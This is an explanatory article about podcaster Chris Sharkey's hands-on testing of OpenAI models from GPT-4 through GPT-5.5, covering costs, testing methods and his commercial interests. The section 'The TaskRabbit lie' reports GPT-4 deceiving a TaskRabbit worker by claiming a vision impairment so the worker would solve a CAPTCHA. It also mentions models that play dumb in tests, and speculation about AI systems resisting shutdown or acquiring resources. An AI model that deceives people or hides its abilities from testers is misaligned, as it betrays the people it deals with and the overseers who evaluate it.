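# Chris Sharkey's hands-on reactions to OpenAI model releases on This Day in AI

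## Who is Chris Sharkey, and how does he test a new OpenAI model?

Chris Sharkey is an Australian software developer who presents *This Day in AI*, an AI podcast, with his brother Michael. The show began in early 2023, and its sixth episode, that March, covered GPT-4 the week OpenAI released it. The brothers have since regularly tried OpenAI's new models within hours or days of their release and discussed the results. The podcast directory Play Podcasts listed 142 episodes by May 2026, with a median length of an hour and 13 minutes. In their show notes, the hosts call themselves "two proudly average tech enthusiasts" and promise no PhDs and no Silicon Valley insights.

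Chris has a stronger background than "average" suggests. Ortto's *About us* page names Michael and Chris Sharkey as founders of the Sydney marketing-software firm. Their first product, Autopilot, helped companies build automated marketing campaigns. The founders returned to Australia in 2018 to rebuild it from scratch, and renamed it Ortto in March 2022. Salesforce Ventures, an investor, lists Chris as co-founder and chief technology officer. *Ortto*, a page by another investor, Blackbird, names Peter Sharkey as a third founder and gives the company's current stage as "Acquired". The evidence that this is the podcast's Chris Sharkey is good but not conclusive. None of these pages mentions the podcast, but the pair of names and the Australian base match, as does what the hosts say about themselves. In This Day in AI Podcast's *We Committed Fraud with OpenAI's New Image Model (and Called Mum)*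 (2026), one of them spoke of "a lot of background in automation".

### From release day to daily use

StationLM's *Is GPT-5.5 Better Than Opus Now?* (2026), a machine transcript of a May 2026 episode, has the fullest account of Chris's routine. Michael asked for his first impressions of GPT-5.5, and Chris said he had added the model to Simtheory, the brothers' paid AI workspace, so that customers could try it, and then forgot about it. Later he spent hours on a problem that Claude Opus could not solve. (Opus is the large model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which also makes the mid-sized Claude Sonnet. In 2026 the hosts judged GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by comparing them with Opus.) On a hunch he gave the problem to GPT-5.5, which solved it. He kept using the new model that day and the next, and by the time of recording it was his default.

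Chris can start this routine only once OpenAI offers the model through its API, the paid service developers use to build the model into their own software. OpenAI does not always do this on release day. In March 2023 the brothers had no API access to GPT-4, and Chris based much of what he said on OpenAI's technical paper. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 appeared in OpenAI's own apps first, so the hosts discussed it that week without having used it. GPT-5.4 reached the API on launch day, but the hosts had used it for only a couple of hours before recording. A "first reaction" on this show can therefore be based on anything from reading the announcement to several days of work with the model.

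Models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI charges developers who use its API by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input. Tokens also measure the context window, which is the most text a model can take into account at once. In the GPT-4 episode of This Day in AI Podcast, Chris explained the context window by pointing out that the larger version of GPT-4 could take in about 25,000 words, enough for all of Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. Three years later, GPT-5.4 had a window of just over a million tokens. For a programmer, the size of the window limits how much of a project the model can work with at once.

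Chris's way of working with a model once he has connected it changed a good deal over those years. He says he used to copy code out of a chat, paste it into his project and test it himself. In This Day in AI Podcast's *We Built Microsoft Teams in 23 Minutes (And You Can Use It)* (2026), the GPT-5.4 episode, he describes setting a goal and leaving. The model makes a plan and issues tool calls, which are requests to run outside software such as a search, a terminal command or a browser action. It reads the results and carries on until it has finished. Developers call this cycle an agentic loop. Chris keeps four or five of these loops going in separate tabs and says five is about his limit.

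To test GPT-5.4, Sharkey picked two tasks that had been "eluding" him and watched how the model approached them. One took around 40 minutes. He also checked whether the model could use the "skills" he had already written for other models. A skill is a saved set of instructions for one kind of job, such as deploying a program. Few published benchmarks include a practical test like this, because it depends on software that only he and his customers have.

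Part of that waiting time is spent on reasoning. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and it bills the tokens used in those steps, called thinking tokens, as output. One of the hosts, probably Chris, said in April 2026 that a hard task can use 30,000 or 40,000 of them, which would cost $0.90 to $1.20 at GPT-5.5's launch price of $30 per million output tokens. Developers can lower the reasoning effort, and Chris had GPT-5.4 on its lowest setting within hours because he dislikes long silences while a model thinks.

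The most useful thing Sharkey reports is probably whether he still uses a model days after launch. Everyone pays attention to a new model at first, and continued use is harder to fake than launch-day enthusiasm. The brothers sometimes revisit a release on air for the same reason, as in an episode of This Day in AI Podcast with a chapter called "GPT-5 1 Week Later".

### What a rescue from a hard problem proves

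Testing a new model on problems that another model failed to solve can make the new one look better than it is. If Opus has spent two hours on a wrong path, almost any strong model might succeed by starting fresh, including Opus itself without the failed work in its context window. Chris does not run that comparison, and he does not look for problems Opus has solved to see whether the new model fails them. Michael described one such problem in the same GPT-5.5 episode. Both models made the same mistake while connecting a piece of software and only Opus recovered, so there is one anecdote in favor of each model.

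Chris also tests models through Simtheory, which controls the tools a model can use and trims old material from the context window during long jobs, so a bad result may be Simtheory's fault. When Google's Gemini 3.1 did badly in his agentic loops, he told Michael that it made him feel "like our system's broken", and he kept trying to prove that the fault was his own. He eventually blamed Gemini because other companies' models coped in the same system. That is a reasonable control, though a system that its makers have tuned around Claude could still put an unfamiliar model at a disadvantage. He also limited his criticism, saying that he still used Gemini models to analyse single documents.

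Sharkey always knows which model he is using. The nearest thing to a blind comparison on the show was accidental. One of the hosts was coding with Opus on a flight to Los Angeles when an outage forced him to switch to GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. The next day he was still using it and had not noticed. The story came up again two weeks later, this time with Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, as the replacement. If a daily user can miss a swap like that, some of the differences the hosts report between leading models may come partly from knowing which model they are using.

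### Snake games, moon landings and diss tracks

The best known of the show's lighter tests is the "snake test", in which a model has to write the old arcade game Snake from a short request. The brothers used it in episode 62 of *This Day in AI Podcast*, in May 2024, to compare leading models with two mystery chatbots that people suspected were OpenAI's. Other episodes have more elaborate versions, such as a "Sink Sub" coding challenge for Claude and Gemini models, mentioned in the show's Apple listing. The notes for the 2025 episode on OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 link to a lunar lander game and an evolution simulation, so that listeners can open the programs and judge for themselves.

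A test like this quickly shows whether a model can turn a vague request into a complete program that runs. A lander needs believable gravity and thrust, and an evolution simulation needs many small parts that interact, so both are harder than snake. Snake is also common in programming tutorials, so a model's training data probably includes hundreds of copies. Success on these tests is weak evidence that a model can work on a large existing project, which is most of what a professional programmer does. Michael made a similar complaint in 2023, when he asked why anyone should care that GPT-4 had helped somebody code a game of Pong.

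Luck also affects the results, because models generate text partly at random. The same request can produce a working game on one try and a broken one on the next. A proper comparison would run each model many times and count the successes using criteria set beforehand. The show's notes include no such comparison, and nobody should expect one from an hour of conversation.

Michael runs the diss track test. He asks each new model to write a rap that boasts about itself and insults its rivals, then plays the finished song to Chris. Michael says he uses the same prompt every time, which makes this the most consistent test on the show and allows a rough comparison across years of releases. The two men judge the wit and wordplay, knowing which model wrote the lyrics. Separate music software produces the tune and the voice, and a good beat can make up for a bad verse. Chris gives the results little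 weight when choosing a model for himself, because he does not do much creative writing with AI.

### A reviewer who sells what he reviews

*Simtheory*, an entry on the software-review site G2, describes Simtheory as a workspace where teams can use many AI models. A customer's post, *My 1‑year with Simtheory AI*, lists models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Amazon, Alibaba and several others. The brothers sell access to OpenAI's models alongside these. Simtheory also supports the podcast, and the show notes usually include an invitation to join.

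This lets Chris see costs that most reviewers don't. One Simtheory experiment, which gave each customer a Windows computer in the cloud for an AI to operate, used up $1.5 million of credits in about two months. At first the brothers passed such credits on to customers and charged less than the tokens were worth. When the subsidies ended, they began charging for every token because "otherwise we would go broke", as one of them said in the GPT-5.5 episode. Customers complained that a balance could run out in half an hour.

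Agentic loops explain much of the shock at the cost. In April 2026 one of the hosts read out an estimate he had requested from GLM 5.1, which put a single chat exchange at about 800 tokens and one agent task at 8,000 to 30,000 input tokens and 3,000 to 8,000 output tokens. At GPT-5.5's launch prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the agent task would cost between 13 and 39 cents, which adds up when somebody runs several at once, all day. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from a language model, but it fits the complaints.

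A host suggested in May that customers might pay about $5 a month for Simtheory itself, on top of their token bill. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* calls this arrangement, a flat fee plus a price per token, a two-part tariff. Under such a plan, the brothers need token prices low enough that customers keep delegating work, and they need customers to believe that delegating is worth it. Chris's excitement about agents may be sincere, since he clearly spends his days with them, but it is also an argument for buying his product.

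His interest in OpenAI in particular is less clear, since he also sells Anthropic's models and has no obvious reason to prefer either company. He does benefit when the best model changes often. Simtheory tells potential customers that "The best model today won't be the best model tomorrow" and that relying on one vendor is a liability, and the hosts support that pitch for free when they pick a new favourite every few months on the podcast. OpenAI also competes with Simtheory. When OpenAI launched "workspace agents" in April 2026, one of the hosts remarked that they were basically Simtheory's assistants inside ChatGPT. This makes it easier to understand why the brothers get irritated when OpenAI puts a model in its own apps before the API.

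The hosts also have evidence from their business, where they can see which models customers choose. In April one of them said that use of GPT-5.4 had jumped at launch and then slowly declined, but he gave no figures. The customers' choices are hardly independent of the hosts' opinions, since some customers presumably found Simtheory through the show. One reviewer on the Apple listing wrote of the brothers, "I never buy or use anything they don't recommend."

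Cost also limits which models Chris tests. He added GPT-5.4 Pro, the expensive version of GPT-5.4, to Simtheory, then deleted it in a panic, afraid he would accidentally spend $1,000 in a few minutes.

### The written record

Some episodes offer firmer evidence than others that a remark is Chris's. The official page for the GPT-4 episode has a transcript with both brothers' names. The GPT-5.4 transcript has only "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", but the podcast's notes for that episode place a chapter called "Chris's Testing" at 3:12, exactly where Speaker B begins to describe his tests, which suggests that Speaker B is Chris.

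The transcripts from April and May 2026 do not separate the two speakers. Sometimes the conversation shows who is speaking, as when Michael asks a question and Chris answers. StationLM's attributions are less reliable. Its April summary credits Michael with "I don't do anything in a non-agentic mode now", but the same speaker then compares finished tasks to presents being unwrapped, a comparison Chris (Speaker B) had made in March.

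Numbers need checking too. The GPT-5.4 transcript gives an earlier model's price as "A$75" per million tokens, evidently a mishearing of "a dollar 75". The hosts also make mistakes, and in May they apologised for quoting the wrong price for a Kimi model in their previous recording.

Such transcripts cover a small part of the show's run. StationLM's *This Day in AI Podcast* lists 148 episodes and includes analyses of ten, all from January to May 2026. For many earlier releases, the published text is only show notes, with chapter titles, links and a joke or two. A chapter entry such as "Model comparisons with lunar injection" gives the subject and start time, but only the audio includes which model did best and which brother thought so.

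## What did he make of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o?

GPT-4 impressed Chris Sharkey before he had used it. In the GPT-4 episode of This Day in AI Podcast, from 17 March 2023, he was convinced, from OpenAI's paper and demonstration, that the model was a big step towards general intelligence and that OpenAI did not much care about the dangers.

Chris rated the larger context window most highly. OpenAI had announced a version of GPT-4 that could take in about 32,000 tokens, and he imagined a lawyer pasting in the whole history of a case for a second opinion, or a doctor doing the same with a patient's records. He also thought a larger window would matter for AI that prompts itself, because an AI that keeps talking to itself fills a small window quickly. Chatbots built on earlier models coped with long conversations by summarising the older messages and sending the summary along with the latest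 few. Chris saw a bigger window, combined with a searchable database for whatever didn't fit, as "the foundations of the next generation of intelligence in this universe". The language is excitable, but he picked the right feature, since the agents he runs in 2026 depend on windows many times larger.

Chris had little patience for people who collected puzzles that GPT-4 couldn't solve. He thought many of them felt threatened, admitted that he did too "in some ways", and said nobody could dismiss everything the model did well by steering it towards things it did badly. That's a fair reply to anyone who calls the model useless, but a poor rule for developers, who need to know where a model fails before putting it in front of customers. Within two weeks, Chris was describing failures he had found himself.

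His harshest comments were about OpenAI. He said the company wanted to "advance at all costs" and took minor steps on safety to avoid bad publicity. Some of his evidence was solid. For example, the paper left out how OpenAI had trained the model and on what hardware. But OpenAI did more work on safety than a company needs to do for appearances. He acknowledged that the paper compared an early version of GPT-4 with the released one and showed how OpenAI had addressed the bad behaviour people had seen in Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing chatbot.

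Chris thought such fixes would fail anyway. He based his argument on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that some systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run them. If GPT-4 is like that, Chris reasoned, its makers can't explain how it works inside, so they can't write rules that keep it safe. That last step doesn't follow, because a company that can't predict every answer may still be able to train a model to give fewer harmful ones, as OpenAI reported doing.

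Chris also misread a passage about the danger of speeding up the AI race. He quoted the paper as recommending "quiet communications" to limit that danger, and later cited it as proof that OpenAI was playing down what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI's point was nearly the opposite. Its forecasters had predicted that a quieter launch would help, but the company had learned from recent releases that keeping quiet does little when a model has new abilities that people can easily use.

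Michael called the week's AI news "vaporware", meaning products that companies announce but don't deliver. Chris agreed about access, saying he hadn't heard of any "regular Joes" getting it, but he never suggested that the model itself lacked substance. The complaint was reasonable on timing, since OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4's ability to interpret images in March and the show was still describing it as newly "widely available" on 20 October, according to My Podcast Data's annotated episode list, *Explorez tous les épisodes de This Day in AI Podcast*.

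### What a full prompt cost

Michael wondered whether OpenAI had capped the number of GPT-4 messages in ChatGPT to save money. Chris replied that he had seen someone calculate that filling all 32,000 tokens would cost between $1 and $3, and the response "could be the same again".

OpenAI's launch price for that version was 6 cents per 1,000 prompt tokens and 12 cents per 1,000 output tokens. The window held 32,768 tokens, so a prompt that filled it would cost 32.768 × $0.06, or $1.97. The estimate was roughly right, but its second half doesn't work because the prompt and response share the window, so a prompt that fills it leaves no room for an answer. If the window were split evenly, the prompt would cost $0.98 and the response $1.97, for a total of $2.95. A more likely request, with 30,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, would cost $1.92.

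Chris concluded that anything built on the full context window would have to be very valuable to its users to make a profit. He added that OpenAI had already cut its prices dramatically with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model behind ChatGPT, and might do so again. OpenAI did later cut prices, and the same full prompt would cost 16 cents at GPT-5.5's launch price in 2026.

He was less successful at explaining the message cap. He doubted that cost was the main reason, since OpenAI could use Microsoft's hardware, and guessed that the company didn't want people showing the model's weaknesses on Twitter. By early June, according to that week's episode notes for This Day in AI Podcast, the brothers were discussing "why OpenAI is constrained by GPUs", the chips that run its models. A chip shortage is a simpler explanation for the cap than fear of embarrassment.

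### The TaskRabbit lie

The GPT-4 episode opens with Michael reading OpenAI's account of a test by the Alignment Research Center, an outside group with early access to the model. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

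Chris said he had been reading about AI systems that realise they are in a test and "play dumb" to hide their full abilities. He called the CAPTCHA story "a great example of that exact logic", but on OpenAI's account it isn't one. A model that plays dumb does badly on purpose to mislead its testers. GPT-4 was trying to succeed, and it misled the worker while writing down its plan where the testers could read it. Later in the episode Chris described it better, saying the model lied because the truth would not have got it what it wanted.

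The incident was still worrying, because a model that will deceive a stranger to finish a task might deceive its owner too. But OpenAI also reported in its paper that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in these early tests. These results were much less alarming than the brothers' subsequent conversation, in which Chris imagined AI systems seeking money, electricity and hardware for themselves.

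### Two predictions

Michael asked how long it would be before AIs were training themselves. "I think it'll be this year," Chris said, "if not already." He pointed to the same tests, in which GPT-4 could pass tasks to copies of itself. Passing tasks to copies isn't training, though, because it doesn't change the model. In a weaker sense his prediction had already come true, because Stanford's Alpaca, a small model the brothers discussed in the same episode, had been trained on text generated by an OpenAI model. But Chris had in mind an AI that builds better AI and leaves people "quite out of the equation", and that did not happen in 2023. By late 2026 AI was writing much of the code at the companies that make it, but people still decided what to train and when to release it.

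Chris gave up the short deadline fairly soon. In the June episode he said he still strongly believed the moment was coming, but flaws in the technology and a lack of chips stood in the way, and he no longer thought it was something to "solve this year".

He also predicted that the general public's access to advanced AI would be "reduced to almost zero". Two weeks after the launch, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In the 31 March episode, Chris called the letter the first step towards taking the technology away from ordinary people. He urged listeners to become "AI hoarders" and save models, data and papers while they could. On 17 March he had asked who cared about running something so much weaker on a laptop, but now he thought models that people could download and run at home were "more important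 than anything".

By 14 April, in episode 10 of This Day in AI Podcast, he said his fears of being cut off were starting to seem less serious because so many good models were now available. In July OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to developers generally, which was the first item in episode 22. By 2026 it was putting GPT-5.4 in the API on launch day. He was right to expect a gap between insiders and everyone else, since AI companies do keep some of their strongest models to themselves or a few selected partners, but he was wrong about public access, which has grown enormously.

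### GPT-4 at work

By the end of March, Chris had used GPT-4 extensively for a week. He found it slower and more expensive than GPT-3.5 but "so much better" at following instructions and explaining its reasoning. He did not have the larger context window, the feature that had excited him most. His version was limited to about 8,000 tokens, double what he was used to but a quarter of what OpenAI had announced.

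He had also noticed that adding one sentence to a prompt, or even one word, could greatly change how consistent the results were, and that GPT-4 sometimes overlooked an explicit instruction. He wondered how it would pick out the most important instruction if that instruction were buried in the middle of 32,000 tokens. He liked one remedy from a Microsoft paper on GPT-4, which was to have several AI agents judge and refine each other's output.

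Two weeks later he was complaining about reliability. He said Dan, his company's director of engineering, was "constantly at me for the lag of GPT-4" because requests kept timing out. With retries, Chris said, an answer could take 20 or 30 seconds, which made live products impossible. This complaint is more useful than anything in the launch episode, because a demonstration can't show how well a service works when many people use it at once.

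He concluded too much from it. Amazon had just announced a service for running models on hardware the customer controls, and Chris predicted that expensive public APIs would not last long. He cited an online comment that the delivery company DoorDash made 10 billion machine-learning predictions a day, which would cost $40 million a day through an ordinary API. That is 0.4 cents per prediction, and few businesses need nearly that many. OpenAI improved its service and cut its prices, and Chris now sells customers access to public APIs, including OpenAI's.

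Around the start of June he said he had been turning to Anthropic's Claude because GPT-4's results "just weren't as good". Other developers were complaining too, and an OpenAI employee replied that the models in the API had not changed. Chris accepted that OpenAI wasn't constantly retraining the underlying model, but suspected that changes to a safety layer on top had made it worse. He called this the "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to favor acceptable answers moves it away from the answers it would otherwise rank highest.

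Chris's supporting evidence was a Microsoft researcher's story about asking successive early versions of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in code. The drawings improved at first, then got worse once OpenAI began to concentrate on safety. This shows that GPT-4 got worse at one odd task before launch, not that it declined afterwards. Chris went further and said that safety training necessarily makes a model worse. That is hard to reconcile with his own praise for how well GPT-4 followed instructions, an ability that comes largely from training on human preferences. He did call his impression "super anecdotal". The fact that he used GPT-4 less is better evidence than his theory about why.

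### GambleGPT

Chris's most memorable experiment that spring was an attempt to beat the bookmakers. The notes for episode 5 of This Day in AI Podcast, from the week before GPT-4's release, already mention AI gambling. He liked "same game multis", bets that pay out only if several things all happen in one match, such as one basketballer scoring 25 points and another taking ten rebounds. These are usually bad value. A bet with five parts, each with an 80% chance, wins only 33% of the time, and the bookmaker also takes a margin.

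He collected player and team statistics for American basketball and Australian football and connected them to a language model with LangChain, a software toolkit. He usually cut large collections of text into chunks and turned each into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings had similar numbers. When he asked a question, the software found the most relevant chunks and put them in the prompt. He cheerfully admitted that he didn't really understand the mathematics. At first the model's answers were mostly warnings that nobody can know the future. He got further by proposing a set of outcomes and asking which one to remove to "disproportionately increase" the chance of winning, then repeating the question to remove the riskiest parts.

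His first bet won, apparently at odds of 4.85 to one. By mid-April a couple of bets had won and a couple had lost, and he was "really disheartened". He blamed lopsided matches, in which a team that is far behind rests its best players and everyone's statistics differ from what was expected. This is a real flaw in the method, because the parts of a same-game bet tend to fail together. He planned to simulate each match many times, and once OpenAI released GPT-4's image recognition, he hoped to use it to read odds from screenshots.

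Four bets are too few to show much about the model's skill. If all four had carried odds like the first, a model with no skill would still have won at least two about one time in five. Chris said that the sample was tiny and the point was to have fun. He never clearly said which model was choosing the bets, so the results aren't evidence for or against GPT-4. The brothers tried the idea again in February 2024, betting $1,000 on horse races to compare GPT-4 with Google's Gemini Ultra and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. The published notes don't include the results.

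### GPT-4 Turbo and custom GPTs

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo at its first developer conference on 6 November 2023. TWiT's *OpenAI DevDay Keynote 2023* (2023) described it as three times cheaper than GPT-4, with a context window of 128,000 tokens. At the launch price of one cent per 1,000 input tokens, filling that window cost $1.28. A developer could send four times as much text as in Chris's March example for about two thirds of the price.

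The company also introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up by describing what they want. *Generative AI as Development Platform* compares the planned store for them to a mobile app store. The brothers built some for This Day in AI Podcast's *EP40* (2023), which came out four days after the announcement. They spent the first 38 minutes on custom GPTs and about 12 on GPT-4 Turbo and its larger context window. In another segment, they asked whether OpenAI's new Assistants API would lock developers in. The API stored conversations and searched documents for developers, which saved them work but made it harder to switch to another company's model. A week later, the brothers asked whether custom GPTs were the future or "all hype", after some had leaked their instructions and data.

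No published transcript gives Chris's answers. His closest recorded comments, from earlier that year, are about other products. In March he said that plugins, an earlier way to connect ChatGPT to outside services, only made it easier to do what developers could already do. In April he praised Amazon for letting customers choose among several companies' models, but noted that Amazon still wanted them on its own platform.

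### GPT-4o and the voice demonstration

The brothers discussed GPT-4o before they knew its name. In late April 2024, a strong model of unexplained origin called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on a public site for comparing chatbots, and they spent 37 minutes of their 3 May episode guessing what it was. The two mystery chatbots in their snake test a week later were its successors, "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" and "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, and an OpenAI researcher confirmed that the second chatbot had been a version of it.

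The brothers went live straight after the launch. The notes for that hour-long episode mention a fast voice assistant like the one in the film *Her* and more testing planned for later in the week. OpenAI's demonstration centred on the voice, but the first users did not get it until late July, so the hosts could try the new model that month but not the new voice. Chris could still compare the demonstration with a voice program he had made himself, which he was already using to talk to an AI in March 2023. He liked it despite "a bit of lag", a problem OpenAI now said it had fixed.

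My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast This Day in AI Podcast* lists 27 minutes on GPT-4o and another seven on voice in the 17 May episode, and a review of the brothers' first two weeks with the model on 24 May. Chris's opinions of its coding and voice are available only in the audio. On 21 June the hosts moved on to Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they discussed so much that a February 2025 episode had a segment called "Addressing our Shilling for Sonnet".

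## Did the reasoning models and GPT-5 live up to their billing in his tests?

By the end of 2025, the brothers mostly thought that OpenAI's reasoning models and GPT-5 had not lived up to their billing for programming. They kept praising Anthropic's Claude models, and in their December show notes they called OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "not great". It is harder to tell how far Chris shared each judgement, because no published transcript covers the episodes on o1, o3-mini, o3 or GPT-5. The remaining sources are the hosts' own notes, a few programs they linked to, and machine-written digests of some episodes on the podcast app Castbox. The digests don't name speakers, so they can suggest what the brothers discussed but not what Chris thought.

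### o1 and the Klarna question

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, in September 2024. *OpenAI’s o1 models recognize and fix mistakes* reports the launch claims that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and beat people with PhDs on a test of physics, biology and chemistry. A year later, the notes for an interview with Jerry Tworek, OpenAI's vice president of research, described o1 more modestly as "a tech demo good at puzzles", according to ivy.fm's *Podcasts about O3*.

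A contest problem fits on a page and has an answer that a computer can check. Chris's work involves large existing projects, where much of the difficulty is finding out what the code already does. At launch, o1-preview also couldn't make tool calls through the API, so it was no use in an agentic loop.

By the time their o1 episode came out, the Sharkey brothers were inviting listeners to try both models in Simtheory. One 14-minute chapter is titled "Evals of OpenAI o1 & Chris Discusses Malicious Uses", but the notes don't include Chris's remarks. Misuse was a familiar subject on the show, whose standing description lists AI prank calls and attempts to phish the brothers' mother. The general worry about reasoning models is that their ability to break a hard job into steps may help a fraudster for the same reason it helps a programmer, and that each step may look harmless by itself.

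The brothers also spent 11 minutes on whether o1 could build a CRM for Klarna. A CRM is a database a company uses to track its customers, and Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had recently said it was dropping the one it bought from Salesforce. The Sharkeys had spent years building marketing software that uses the same kind of records, so they were well placed to judge. A model can produce the forms and tables of a simple CRM fairly easily. A big company also needs to import years of messy data and control which employees can see what, which is much harder. The notes don't include the brothers' answer or a link to a finished program.

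### o3-mini and "shilling for Sonnet"

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, on 31 January 2025. The brothers reviewed it a week later in episode 92 of the This Day in AI Podcast, *o3-mini, Deep Research, Gemini 2.0 Flash & Pro + lols* (2025). Programmers were wondering whether it would replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their usual choice. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA* suggested that o1 might still suit tasks that needed broader knowledge, although o3-mini could make up for some of that by searching the web.

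In Castbox's digest of the episode, the hosts find o3-mini faster than o1 and easier to use every day. They like that it gives complete coding solutions and streams its text as it writes. Their main complaint is that long answers are inconsistent. The digest also describes a "one-path" problem, in which a model follows a single line of reasoning without exploring alternatives. The suggested remedy is to have several models work together, an idea Chris had already found appealing in 2023.

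The brothers sensibly gave more time to reasoning models as agents (29 minutes) than to o3-mini (17). If a model can only reply in a chat, the programmer has to copy, paste and test its code, even when it plans well. With tool calls, the model can check whether its plan works and try another if it doesn't.

A later eight-minute chapter was called "Addressing our Shilling for Sonnet & My Week with o1 Experience". "My" must refer to one of the brothers, but neither the notes nor the digest identifies him. The title could mean that he spent a week with o1 to find out whether his preference for Sonnet was only a habit. That would have been a good reply to the charge of shilling and a better test than a launch-day demonstration, but there isn't enough evidence to credit it to Chris.

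The charge looks weak if "shilling" means promoting Sonnet for gain, since the brothers sell access to OpenAI's models too. They were also willing to suspect Anthropic, and in September 2025 they discussed whether it intentionally degraded its models, much as Chris had suspected OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse two years earlier. In 2026 Chris made GPT-5.5 his default. Habit is a more serious concern, because somebody who has used Sonnet every day for months knows how to phrase requests for it and then tests a new model with instructions written for Sonnet.

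### Three models in one week

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for developers, and two days later the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The company was under pressure from competitors. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI's new reasoning models* that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open reasoning model, Anthropic had combined quick answers and step-by-step reasoning in one model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten o3-mini on many benchmarks.

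The brothers spent less than five minutes on their "lunar injection" comparison, and the notes don't rank the models. They spent another five minutes on the o3 rap, "Greg's Back", whose title presumably refers to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Neither test could show much about how the models would handle a large codebase.

A four-minute chapter near the end of This Day in AI Podcast's episode was closer to Chris's later work. The brothers said the next test for models was "chained tool calling", in which a model uses the result of one call to decide on the next. For example, it might find a failing test, open the file responsible, change a line and run the test again. An early mistake spoils every later step. If each call has a 95% chance of being right and the model never recovers from an error, a chain of ten succeeds about 60% of the time and a chain of thirty about 21%. A small difference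 in reliability between two models can therefore decide which one a programmer trusts with a long job.

Price was an obstacle to using o3 this way. It launched at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In June OpenAI cut both prices by 80%, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called "a pretty huge shake-up in LLM pricing". At $2 and $8, o3 cost the same as GPT-4.1 and less than Claude Sonnet 4.

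### GPT-5 on launch day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to very high expectations. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* explained, GPT-4 had been such a large improvement that people had used the name "GPT-5" ever since to speculate about the next generation of AI. The day after the release, the brothers published a special episode, This Day in AI Podcast's *GPT-5 SPECIAL EDITION* (2025), and spent 51 of its 109 minutes on first impressions.

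The hosts began with OpenAI's livestream. According to Castbox's digest, they complain that it failed to show what GPT-5 could do, but acknowledge that it's difficult to demonstrate a better model in a way everyone can relate to. The notes for AI Explained Official Podcast's *GPT-5 has Arrived* also describe an "underwhelming livestream" and mention "chart crimes", then call GPT-5 a good model. It is fair to criticise a poor presentation, but that is a fault in OpenAI's marketing and doesn't affect how well the model writes code.

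The digest should be read with some care. It expands MCP as "Multi-purpose Command Processors", but the term means Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. It also praises GPT-5's "cost-effective pricing" and "larger context window", but lists "limited context window and high cost" as its main limitations.

Both descriptions of the context window could be true, because GPT-5's 400,000 tokens in the API were twice the standard window of Claude Sonnet 4 but less than half that of GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison's June figures for the other models allow a cost comparison for an agent task with 30,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, the upper end of the estimate one of the hosts read out in 2026.

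| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 | $0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (shorter prompts) | $1.25 | $10 | $0.12 |
| o3 after the June cut | $2 | $8 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $3 | $15 | $0.21 |
| o3 at launch | $10 | $40 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $75 | $1.05 |

On these figures, GPT-5 cost about a ninth as much as Opus. But the table uses the same token count for every model, and reasoning models use extra tokens for thinking. If GPT-5 used another 20,000 thinking tokens on the task, the cost would rise to 32 cents, more than Sonnet in the table, so a developer could reasonably be annoyed by the total cost despite the generous listed prices.

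### Research before action

The digest rates GPT-5 highly for research but criticises its approach to tool calls, describing it as "less agentic than models like Sonnet and Opus", with a strategy that favours research over action. Suppose someone asks an assistant to move a meeting. A more agentic model might check the calendar and move it, while one that favours research might also read the related emails and look up everyone's time zone, then report when the meeting could be without moving it.

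This tendency can be useful in an unfamiliar codebase, where reading several files before changing one may keep the model from breaking the others. It is more of a nuisance when the user has already decided what to do, because every extra search uses time and tokens. Developers can reduce it by lowering the reasoning effort or telling the model when to stop searching. The brothers had only a day with the API version before the special, which is not much time to learn how to prompt a new model, and their system had been running Claude for a long time.

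They did try building things with it. The digest mentions an interactive 3D solar system and a strategy game in the style of *Command & Conquer*. It also mentions a comparison with Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.1, but no winner. Among the new API controls it covers is one that forces an answer to match a pattern set by the developer. If a program needs a date in a particular format, the model can't return it in another. This may be more useful than game demos to someone who runs a product like Simtheory, because unexpected formatting is a common reason software fails to read a model's output.

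### How others judged it that week

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, reached a similar judgement. It considered GPT-5 state of the art in most respects but not a major advance on competing systems, or even on OpenAI's other recent models. Tworek later described GPT-5 as roughly an "o3.1", suggesting a small improvement on o3.

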